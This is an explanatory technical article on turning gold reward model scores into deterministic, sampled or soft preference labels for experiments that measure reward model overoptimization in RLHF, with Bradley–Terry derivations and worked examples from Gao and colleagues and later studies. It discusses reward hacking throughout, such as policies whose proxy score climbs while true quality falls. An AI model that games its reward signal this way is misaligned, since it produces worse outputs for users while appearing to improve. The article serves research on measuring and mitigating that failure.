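# Generating synthetic preference labels from gold reward scores

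## What is a gold reward model, and why are its scores turned into comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to adjust a language model after its initial training so that people find its answers better. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will pick. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers then tune the language model to produce answers that score well, using the score in place of human judgment. Because the score is an imperfect substitute, tuning too hard for it can make it keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization.

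Measuring overoptimization takes far more quality judgments than researchers can afford to collect from annotators, so many experiments replace the annotators with a large, fixed reward model, called the gold reward model. Researchers define its scores as the true quality of the responses. They turn these scores into comparisons like those an annotator would produce and train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on them. They then optimize against the proxy and use the gold model to check whether the responses actually improved.

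### How comparisons become a score

These experiments roughly copy the human-labeling procedure that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used at OpenAI, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, to train models that summarize Reddit posts. For each post, the researchers drew summaries from several sources, sent pairs to paid labelers and asked which was better. They then took a language model that could already summarize, added a layer that outputs one number, and trained it to predict the labelers' choices.

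A choice of this kind records only which response the annotator preferred. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred response need not be correct, since both responses can be wrong and one still be better. Some labeling interfaces ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers have commonly reduced the answer to a binary signal before training the reward model.

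To get from such choices to scores, reward modeling relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of the field. Each response has a score r, and the probability that response a beats response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

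Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Put differently, the score gap is the log-odds of the preference. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison in which the labeler picked a, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))

A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and the loss falls toward zero as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and the model's zero point is arbitrary.

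### Optimizing against the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. For each prompt, the policy (the language model) writes n responses, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The policy doesn't change, and a larger n only means searching through more responses.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, in many small updates that make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

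R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy, π₀ the policy before reinforcement learning, and λ the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The average of the log ratio in that formula over the new policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far optimization has gone. For best-of-n sampling, researchers compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice. If a prompt has only two possible answers, each equally likely,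 the formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence never exceeds 0.69.

Stiennon and colleagues also observed overoptimization with human judges. They trained several policies, each optimized more strongly than the last against an early version of their reward model, and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a recurring pattern in RLHF training in which the training reward keeps climbing while downstream evaluations peak and then decline.

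### Why a model replaces the annotators

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and collecting their training set took thousands of labeler hours. Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract with a commercial vendor at about $500,000.

Those figures are for training a reward model once. A study of overoptimization has to measure true quality at every degree of optimization, for every reward model under study. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) say they avoided human labelers because estimating a preference rate takes many labels, the effects are small, and fitting a curve takes many measurements. A preference rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.5/√N after N independent comparisons, so getting the standard error down to one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons. Measuring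 twenty points on a curve for each of ten reward models would take about 500,000, nearly eight times the size of Stiennon and colleagues' dataset.

Scoring responses with a gold model takes only computing time. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored all 12.5 million with both the proxy and the gold model. The job took roughly 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

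### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues used the reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project on instruction-following models, as their gold model. It had 6 billion (6B) parameters. Their main policy was a 1.2B-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The policy produced pairs of responses to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the label always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. They also tried drawing labels at random, and mention noisier results. Of the resulting 100,000 comparisons, they used 90,000 for training and held back the other 10% to measure how well each proxy predicted unseen labels.

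The proxies had the same architecture as the gold model and ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because they did hardly better than chance. It then optimized against each remaining proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores along the way. Afterwards it shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescaled the proxy scores to correct a miscalibration caused by the labeling rule.

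For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The coefficient α is the initial slope, or how much true quality improves per unit of distance while optimization is still light. The coefficient β sets how fast further optimization reduces that gain. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, where the gain is 1.25. Best-of-n sampling reaches that distance at an n of about 1,400. Halving β would double both the distance to the peak and its height.

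The curve for reinforcement learning has a logarithm in place of the second d: R = d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues chose both forms by trying candidates on their data, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for either. The best-of-n form has stronger support because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The KL formula is a fixed function of n, so the fit still describes how gold score varies with n even on prompts where the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives.

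The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. Where α is smaller than the slope of the proxy score, Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the proxy, because selection partly favors responses whose proxy scores are too high by luck. They attribute β mostly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data, on which proxy and gold scores diverge. If they are right, the labeling rule could affect both coefficients, since it determines how much noise the labels contain and what the proxy learns to extrapolate from.

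Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. For best-of-n sampling, the coefficients α and β both changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size and only β varied.

Training on more comparisons also helped, though less regularly, and proxies of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000. Averaged across sizes, the loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Predicting 50% for every comparison would give a loss of 0.693. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.684.

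A 6B policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2B policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the team thought this result could depend heavily on its training settings. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a comparable gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

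One example from the paper illustrates the averages. A proxy with 12 million parameters scored responses to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100 responses, the proxy's highest score went to a sentence about a tornado, which received 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. Among 30,000, it went to a remark about potholes, which received 0.95 from the proxy and 0.55 from the gold model. The gold model rated the pothole remark above "A sponge". Most people would not, but this doesn't count as an error in the experiment, where "better" means a higher gold score.

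The design is still in use with newer models. Coste and colleagues rebuilt it with openly available models, using a 7B gold model and proxies of up to 1.3B parameters, and in some runs they deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists two gold models, the 8B reward model Skywork and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a 32B gold model that compares two responses and picks the better one, so there is no score to convert. Their gold model agreed with the ranking by Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. They caution that their main results are conditional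 on this learned reference, and the same caution applies to every study of this type. Gao and colleagues left open whether their curves would carry over to real settings.

### Why the proxy does not see the scores

A gold reward model gives every response a numerical score, but researchers keep only which response scored higher. They do this to imitate the collection of human preferences, where labelers report choices and nobody observes a score. The reward model being trained has to infer a scale from many such choices.

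Training the proxy directly on gold scores would make its task easier, because it would receive a precise number for each response on a scale shared by all prompts. A comparison provides at most one bit of information about two responses to the same prompt, and doesn't show how either compares with responses to other prompts. From the overoptimization curve of a proxy trained on the scores, we would learn about copying a large model into a small one, but little about learning from annotators.

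A proxy trained directly on the scores can still be overoptimized. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a proxy trained to predict an expert model's numerical scores. Reinforcement learning overoptimized against it within 200 steps in every round, even though the researchers updated the proxy between rounds. They compared it with a proxy that had also learned from the expert's written feedback, so the result does not show whether scores or pairwise labels make a proxy more resistant to overoptimization.

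### One pair, three possible labels

An experimenter who has decided to use comparisons can choose among three rules for producing them from the scores. Suppose the gold model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.7. The score gap, written Δ, is then 0.5.

| Rule | Label for the pair | The same pair, labeled 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 (A preferred) | A wins every time |
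| Sampled, with probability σ(Δ/T) | 1 with probability 0.62, otherwise 0 (at T = 1) | A wins about 620 times, B about 380 |
| Soft | 0.62 (at T = 1) | 0.62 every time |

The temperature T controls how random the choice between A and B is. At T = 0.1 the probability that A wins rises to 0.99, and at T = 5 it drops to 0.52. All three kinds of label use the same loss, −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g), where p is the label and g is the proxy's score for A minus its score for B. When p = 1, this reduces to the formula for a human choice.

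If A had scored 5.2 instead of 1.2, the deterministic label would still be 1. The soft label would move from 0.62 to 0.99.

Published experiments differ in whether they use deterministic or sampled labels. Gao and colleagues used deterministic labels. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also used them, training its proxy on 20,000 pairs in which the response with the higher gold score was always preferred. Aouad and colleagues ran their experiment once with deterministic labels and once with labels sampled at T = 1. The gold model and the pairs were the same in both runs, but 33.6% of the 300,000 labels changed. How much does the choice of rule affect the overoptimization these experiments measure?

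## What does a reward model learn when the higher score always wins?

Deterministic labels don't record how far apart two gold scores are, but a proxy trained on them still scores every response. The distances between its scores therefore come largely from the length of training and the proxy's own errors. These distances can affect a study of overoptimization that uses reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the proxy scores, but not one that uses best-of-n sampling, which depends only on their order.

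### The labels keep the order and lose the gaps

Suppose the gold model scores four responses to the same prompt as 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and each of the six possible pairs is labeled with the higher-scoring response. A proxy that scores the responses 0, 1, 2 and 3 matches all six labels. So does one that scores them 0, 50, 51 and 52, although it puts the large gap between the first and second responses instead of the second and third. Labeling the pairs again would add nothing, because the labels would not change.

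Bradley–Terry probabilities would separate these cases. At a temperature of 1, the better response wins 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 88% of the time when it is 2, so an experimenter who drew many labels for each pair could estimate the gaps. This is expensive with human annotators. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating a preference probability near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 annotations per pair. Preference datasets usually have one, and training on it treats the preference as certain. The resulting errors in human data are partly random and can average out over similar pairs, but the errors from deterministic labels are systematic, because the better response always wins in both the 52.5% pair and the 88% pair, however large the dataset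 is.

The size of the gap between two responses' scores partly predicts how consistently a judge will choose between them. Lin and colleagues took 512 pairs from a dataset of human preferences, scored the responses with a reward model and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest score gaps, but for fewer than 40% of those in the fifth with the smallest.

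The labels also don't determine the relative scale of scores on different prompts. A proxy could spread its scores for coding questions over a range of 10 and its scores for poems over a range of 1 without contradicting any label, even if the gold model used the same range for both.

### Why the scores have no upper limit

With a soft label p, the loss is lowest at one particular gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives the standard result that the best gap equals the log-odds of the preference:

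g = log[p / (1 − p)]

With a label of p = 0.62, the loss is lowest at a gap g of 0.5, which is the gold gap that produced the label. As p approaches 1, the minimum moves outward, to 4.6 at p = 0.99 and 9.2 at p = 0.9999. At p = 1 the loss is −log σ(g), which has no minimum. It falls from 0.313 at a gap of 1 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, but never reaches zero. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that, for binary labels in general, a target probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward, which makes training prone to overfitting.

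The same argument applies to a whole dataset if the proxy can order every training pair correctly. Doubling all of the proxy's scores doubles every gap, which lowers the loss on every pair without making the proxy any better at telling good responses from bad. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so no finite set of scores minimizes it. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts the logistic loss used for reward models with the hinge loss, which drops to zero once the gap exceeds a fixed margin. When a model can separate the preferred responses from the others perfectly, both losses lead to a similar dividing line, but the logistic loss also drives the size of the predictions toward infinity.

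The gap g between the two scores grows more slowly as training continues. For large gaps the slope of the loss is roughly −e^(−g), so pairs that are already far apart contribute little to the gradient. In the simplest case, where gradient descent adjusts the gap of a single pair directly, the gap grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and doubling the length of training adds about 0.7 to it. The final size of the scores therefore depends on when the researcher stops training.

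Deterministic labels also fall outside the theory that justifies treating Bradley–Terry scores as measurements. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true reward up to an added constant. The proof assumes that preferences follow Bradley–Terry probabilities, and its error bound divides by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This multiplies errors by about 4 when p is near 0.525 and by about 1,000 when p is near 0.999, which is why the paper recommends comparing responses of similar quality. Deterministic labels set p to 1 for every pair, even those with a gold gap of 0.1, for which Bradley–Terry gives p = 0.525.

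Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) observed the growth in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They used ArmoRM as the gold model to pick the better response in 51,200 pairs, then trained proxies from two model families on these labels. A proxy scores a response by multiplying its final internal representation of the response, a list of numbers, by a list of learned weights. The overall size of the weights stayed close to its starting value, but the difference between the two responses' representations kept growing, both on average and in spread, and became very large for some pairs.

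Hong and colleagues think this dispersion is the main reason their proxies did worse on unfamiliar data, and they tested the idea by changing the loss. With a loss that widens the gaps further, agreement with the gold model fell in all 16 tabulated tests (four proxies on four kinds of data). A hinge loss, which should have helped if growing gaps were the whole problem, beat the standard loss for only two of the four proxies on new prompts with responses from unfamiliar language models.

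The paper's remedy is to penalize the square of the average score in each training batch, which did better than the standard loss in 15 of the 16 tests. For a 3B proxy on the most unfamiliar data, it raised the rank correlation with the gold model from 0.587 to 0.611. However, the penalty is zero for a pair scored +100 and −100, so it does not directly limit the gap between the two scores. The experiments show that these gaps grow during training, but they are weaker evidence that this growth causes the poor generalization.

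### What stops the growth

Few proxies are accurate enough for their scores to grow without limit. With the standard loss, Hong and colleagues' proxies correctly ordered 81% to 85% of new pairs from their training prompts. Large gaps between scores greatly increase the loss on pairs that a proxy orders wrongly. A proxy that orders 85% of pairs correctly and gives every pair a gap of 5 has an average loss of 0.76, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by scoring all responses equally. With gaps of 1.7, its loss would be 0.42. Researchers who stop training when the loss on held-out comparisons stops falling will therefore stop before the scores become very large.

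Training only once on each comparison has a similar effect, because the proxy has not seen any pair before and gets some of them wrong. With more passes it can memorize the labels, although when Gao and colleagues tried four passes on a small dataset, the gold score after optimization did not change.

Regularization, which penalizes large weights or scores, can give the loss a minimum at finite scores even when the proxy fits every label. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the drift of preference probabilities toward 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, and proves that its regularized loss has a single minimum at a finite level of confidence. The paper concludes that this prevents "over-optimization", its term for the drift. A proxy with moderate scores can still rank a bad response above a good one, and best-of-n sampling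 can still select the bad one.

### How mistakes restore some of the gaps

A proxy's mistakes also carry information about the gold gaps, because they are most common where the gap is small. Suppose the proxy can estimate the gold gap only with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s. Among pairs with an estimated gap of m, the first response has the higher gold score in a fraction Φ(m/s) of them, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss is lowest when the proxy's gap equals the log-odds of that fraction, so the proxy's uncertainty plays the role that randomness in the labels would otherwise play.

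| Size of the proxy's error (s) | Best proxy gap when the estimated gold gap is 0.1 | Best proxy gap when the estimated gold gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.7 |

The larger gold gap is 20 times the smaller one. With an error of 2, the larger proxy gap is 21 times the smaller, which is nearly the right proportion. With an error of 0.5, it is 32 times the smaller. In this idealized case, a less accurate proxy preserves the proportions better, and a perfect proxy would not preserve them at all.

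The proxy's scores are still on the wrong scale, because their size depends on the proxy's accuracy and not on the gold model's confidence. A more accurate proxy tends to produce larger scores from the same labels, which complicates a study that plots the scores of small and large proxies on the same axis.

### Gao and colleagues' recalibration

Gao and colleagues describe their labels as miscalibrated because the labels leave out the gold model's confidence. After the experiments, they rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1 and multiplied each proxy's scores by a separate factor. They chose each factor to minimize the average cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons with soft labels.

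Suppose the proxy has learned evenly spaced scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four responses with gold scores of 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The best factor to multiply the proxy scores by, over the six pairs, is about 0.79, which gives 0, 0.79, 1.57 and 2.36.

| Gold gap | Gold probability that the better response wins | Proxy gap after rescaling | Proxy probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (two pairs) | 52.5% | 0.79 | 68.7% |
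| 1.9 | 87.0% | 0.79 | 68.7% |
| 2.0 (two pairs) | 88.1% | 1.57 | 82.8% |
| 2.1 | 89.1% | 2.36 | 91.4% |

The overall range is now close to that of the gold scores. But the proxy is still too confident about the nearly tied pairs and not confident enough about the pair with a gap of 1.9, because their proxy gaps were equal before the rescaling and multiplying them by the same factor kept them equal.

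### Best-of-n sampling depends only on order

Gao and colleagues state that the recalibration does not affect best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n selects the response with the highest score, and multiplying all scores by a positive number cannot change which response that is. Neither can any other transformation that preserves the order of the scores, even if a different one is used for each prompt. The gold score of the selected responses therefore stays the same, as do the fitted curve and its coefficients α and β.

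The factor does change the height of the proxy curve, so it also changes the difference between the proxy slope and α, which Gao and colleagues attribute to noise. If a different calibration method doubled the factor, the proxy slope would double while α stayed the same, and the apparent effect of noise would increase even though the responses hadn't changed. Their conclusions about the peak in gold score don't depend on the factor.

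The labeling rule can still affect best-of-n sampling by changing how the proxy ranks responses. At the start of training, when the proxy's gap is zero, the slope of the loss has a magnitude of 0.5 for every deterministic label. With soft labels, the magnitude would be 0.025 for a gold gap of 0.1 and 0.38 for a gold gap of 2. Deterministic labels therefore give nearly tied pairs as much influence as clear ones. A small proxy that cannot fit all the labels may then make different ranking mistakes than it would with soft labels, and rescaling its scores afterwards cannot correct them.

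### Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the scores

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues claim only that the recalibration likely has no impact. They point to Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into policy updates. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies both by 10 and leaves the update almost unchanged. They allow for slight differences due to algorithmic details. One such detail could be the second network that PPO usually trains to predict rewards. It would need longer to reach predictions ten times as large, because Adam's steps do not grow with the rewards.

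The argument holds only if every part of the training objective grows by the same factor, and a KL penalty does not grow with the scores. Doubling the proxy scores therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty weight λ. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ e^(r/λ). If the four responses start out equally likely and λ is 1, this policy chooses the top response 46% of the time with the gold scores and 64% of the time with proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Doubling those proxy scores raises the figure to 86%.

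A proxy with the wrong scale causes little trouble for Gao and colleagues' main results, because they set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of experiments. In that set, the penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the wrong scale would probably change the divergence each penalty produced but not the relation between divergence and gold score.

A comparison of two proxies at the same penalty weight is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues trained one policy against a standard proxy and another against a proxy trained with their batch penalty. The penalty on each policy had a weight of 0.05. The first policy's gold score stopped improving halfway through training, while the second's kept rising. If the standard proxy's scores were more spread out, the same weight would have restrained the first policy less, which could explain part of the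 difference.

Even without a penalty, the gaps between scores affect reinforcement learning because it maximizes an average. Suppose one policy always gives the response with a gold score of 0.1, and a second gives the worst response three times out of four and the best one the rest of the time. The second policy is better, with an average gold score of 0.525. But a proxy that scores the four responses 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives the first policy an average of 1 and the second an average of 0.75. The proxy ranks the wrong policy higher even though it orders all four responses correctly, and multiplying its scores by any positive number doesn't change this.

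A policy that could choose any response would eventually settle on the top one under either set of scores. But overoptimization curves also cover the training before that point, and a policy has to improve on many prompts at once with the same parameters. If the proxy's scores are widely spread for one type of prompt, reinforcement learning will favor improvements on that type, even where the gold score would rise less than on other prompts.

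### What one factor cannot repair

A single factor would correct the proxy's gaps if training stretched them all in the same proportion. The calculation with normally distributed errors shows one reason it would not, which is that a proxy can be more accurate on some prompts than on others. For a gold gap of 1, the best proxy gap is 3.8 where the proxy's error is 0.5, but only 0.8 where the error is 2. A factor that reduced the first gap to 1 would reduce the second to about 0.2.

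Another cause is the way the proxy represents the responses. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the strength of a training update depends on both the proxy's prediction error and the distance between its representations of the two responses. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, they measured larger updates where the representations were further apart. Two solutions to a problem can look almost identical even though one contains a fatal mistake, and the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, had the most similar representations and received the weakest updates.

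Xie and colleagues worked with existing preference datasets, but their analysis suggests how deterministic gold labels could distort the score gaps a reward model learns. If only the final weights change, one step of plain gradient descent widens a pair's gap in proportion to the square of the distance between its two representations. If one pair has twice the distance of another, the first step widens its gap four times as much. If the two pairs also have no features in common, the more distant pair's gap eventually stays larger by about log 4, or 1.4, however long training continues. Deterministic labels can therefore produce a larger gap for responses that look very different than for responses that look alike, even when the gold gaps are equal. With soft labels, both gaps would settle at the values set by the gold scores.

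To counter the imbalance, Xie and colleagues gave more weight to pairs with similar representations. This raised the accuracy of a 2B reward model on reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7%. It also improved best-of-n sampling with up to 402 responses per prompt, where a 7B gold model scored the selected responses higher than those selected by a 2B model trained with the standard loss. Because best-of-n depends only on order, the imbalance must have affected which responses the reward model ranked highest, as well as the distances between them.

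Xie and colleagues also tested two losses that include the strength of each preference. The 2B model's average accuracy was 72.3% with the standard loss, 71.2% with one of these losses and 72.5% with the other. A 3B model did slightly worse with both than with the standard loss. Label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 with a somewhat lower number, reduced accuracy in both models. It keeps the scores finite but doesn't restore information about the gaps, because every pair gets the same target. Xie and colleagues suspect that including preference strengths sometimes hurt because the recorded strengths were noisy. These results don't show whether gap information would improve reinforcement learning against a proxy, because a gold model would supply exact strengths and an accuracy benchmark tests only the order of responses.

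## What changes when labels are drawn at random from the score gap?

Drawing labels at random restores information about the size of the score gap to the dataset, because the worse response wins more often when the two scores are close. But it also makes many labels wrong, and the experimenter has to choose a temperature, which controls the error rate.

### The sampling procedure

An experimenter produces one sampled label in five steps:

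1. The policy writes two responses, A and B, to the same prompt.
2. The gold model scores both, which gives the score gap Δ.
3. The experimenter computes p = σ(Δ/T), the probability that A wins.
4. A random number generator draws u, uniformly between 0 and 1. If u is below p, the label marks A as preferred, and otherwise B.
5. The dataset keeps the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The proxy never receives the scores, p or u.

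With Δ = 0.5 and T = 1, p is 0.62. A draw of 0.45 makes A the winner, and a draw of 0.80 makes B the winner even though its gold score is lower.

Adding random noise to Δ and marking A as preferred whenever the sum is positive would produce labels with the same probabilities. The noise has to follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, with a standard deviation of about 1.8T. The temperature T is therefore in the same units as the gold scores, and its effect depends on how large the gaps are.

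Most wrong labels fall on pairs with close gold scores. The table shows how they are distributed at T = 1, assuming the gold scores of the two responses are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

| Size of the gold gap | Share of pairs | How often the worse response wins | Share of all wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 52% | 38% | 73% |
| 1 to 2 | 32% | 20% | 23% |
| Above 2 | 16% | 7% | 4% |

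### Why the proxy can recover the gaps

With many sampled labels, the average loss is lowest when the proxy's gap g equals the log-odds of the preference, as with soft labels, and here the log-odds are Δ/T. A proxy can reach this minimum on every pair at once by giving each response the score

r(x, y) = r*(x, y)/T + c(x)

where r* is the gold score and c(x) is any constant that depends only on the prompt. For the four responses with gold scores of 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, enough sampled labels at T = 1 would lead the proxy to those same scores, give or take a constant. At T = 0.5 it would learn 0, 0.2, 4 and 4.2. Deterministic labels are equally compatible with 0, 1, 2 and 3.

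The labels don't determine c(x), so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

Recovering the score gaps does not require many labels per pair, provided the proxy can learn from similar pairs. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that when labels are drawn with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the squared errors of the estimated gaps over all n comparisons sum to at most 2e log(Mn/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where M is the number of candidate reward functions. With a million candidates, 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the sum is at most 154, or 0.0015 per comparison, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.04 in the gap. The result assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, and it limits the error on the compared pairs, not on the unusual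 responses that strong optimization can find.

The number of labels needed also depends on the temperature. If an experimenter labels one pair n times, the standard error of the estimated gold gap is roughly T/√(n p(1 − p)). For a gold gap of 1 and 100 labels, the standard error is 1.0 at T = 5, where the labels are close to coin flips, and 0.23 at T = 1. It reaches its minimum of 0.15 at T = 0.42, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and rises again at lower temperatures. At T = 0.1, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 labels, so 100 labels would almost certainly all agree and would give no more information about the gap than deterministic labels.

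When labels are sampled, a proxy with the right order but the wrong gaps has a higher average loss than one with the right gaps. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) claims that the Bradley–Terry objective captures only the relative order of preferences, so a reward can minimize the loss perfectly and still be arbitrarily far from the gold reward. This seems to contradict the recovery argument, but the claim is right only for deterministic labels and is too strong for sampled ones. Even with sampled labels, a proxy can still be far from the gold reward on pairs unlike those in the dataset, where the labels don't directly limit its error. And if T is not 1, even a perfectly trained proxy has scores on a different scale from the gold model's.

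### Sampled labels and soft labels

An experimenter who has computed p could train the proxy on it directly, as a soft label, instead of using it to draw a 0 or a 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to g is σ(g) − p with a soft label and σ(g) − y with a sampled label y. Since y is 1 with probability p, the two gradients are equal on average, but the sampled one has a variance of p(1 − p).

For a single pair, the noise from sampling labels can be much larger than the signal. If the proxy still scores both responses equally in the pair with p = 0.62, the soft label gives a gradient of −0.12 every time. The sampled label gives −0.5 with probability 0.62 and +0.5 with probability 0.38, which averages −0.12 but has a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging about 16 independent labels reduces the noise to the size of the signal.

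Randomly drawn labels give the same gradient on average as soft labels only if they are redrawn each time they are used. In practice, experimenters draw each label once and store it, so a proxy trained for three epochs gets the same random errors three times and can start to memorize them. Soft labels avoid this problem because they contain no random errors.

Soft labels are therefore the more efficient way to copy a gold model, but they imitate human data poorly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree about a pair. One annotator's choice doesn't show what proportion of others would have chosen differently, but a soft label gives that proportion exactly, as if an unlimited number of annotators had voted on every pair.

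An experimenter who knows T can convert a soft label p back into the exact score gap, using Δ = T log[p/(1 − p)]. Training on soft labels is therefore a form of training on gold score differences, and the proxy no longer has to learn the scale from choices. A study that uses soft labels could measure how much overoptimization remains without label noise, but not how a proxy would perform when trained on one human choice per pair.

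Some designs fall between a single sampled label and a soft label. If a human dataset has five votes per pair, an experimenter can draw five labels per pair and train on the fraction that favored A, which reduces the variance to p(1 − p)/5. Soft labels are also useful for evaluation, where less noise is better, as in Gao and colleagues' recalibration.

### How much noise a temperature adds

The standard-normal example makes it possible to calculate how often sampled labels agree with deterministic ones. If the two gold scores are independent with a variance of 1, the gap Δ is normal with a variance of 2. A sampled label favors the higher-scoring response with probability σ(|Δ|/T), and averaging this over all gaps gives

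agreement = 2 ∫₀^∞ σ(√2 z/T) φ(z) dz

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral has no simple solution, but σ(x) is close to Φ(x/1.7), and with this substitution the agreement becomes

agreement ≈ 1/2 + arctan(√2/(1.7T))/π

The approximation gives 82.8% at T = 0.5, 72.1% at T = 1 and 62.5% at T = 2. Numerical integration of the original formula gives the slightly different values in the table.

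| Temperature | Sampled label agrees with the deterministic one | Two sampled labels for the same pair agree | Sampled labels needed to replace one deterministic label early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 90% | 86% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 76.0% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 72.5% | 63.7% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 63.1% | 55.1% | 6.3 |

Two labels sampled independently for the same pair of responses agree less often than a sampled label and a deterministic one, because either sampled label can be wrong. The two sampled labels agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability that a sampled label prefers the response with the higher gold score.

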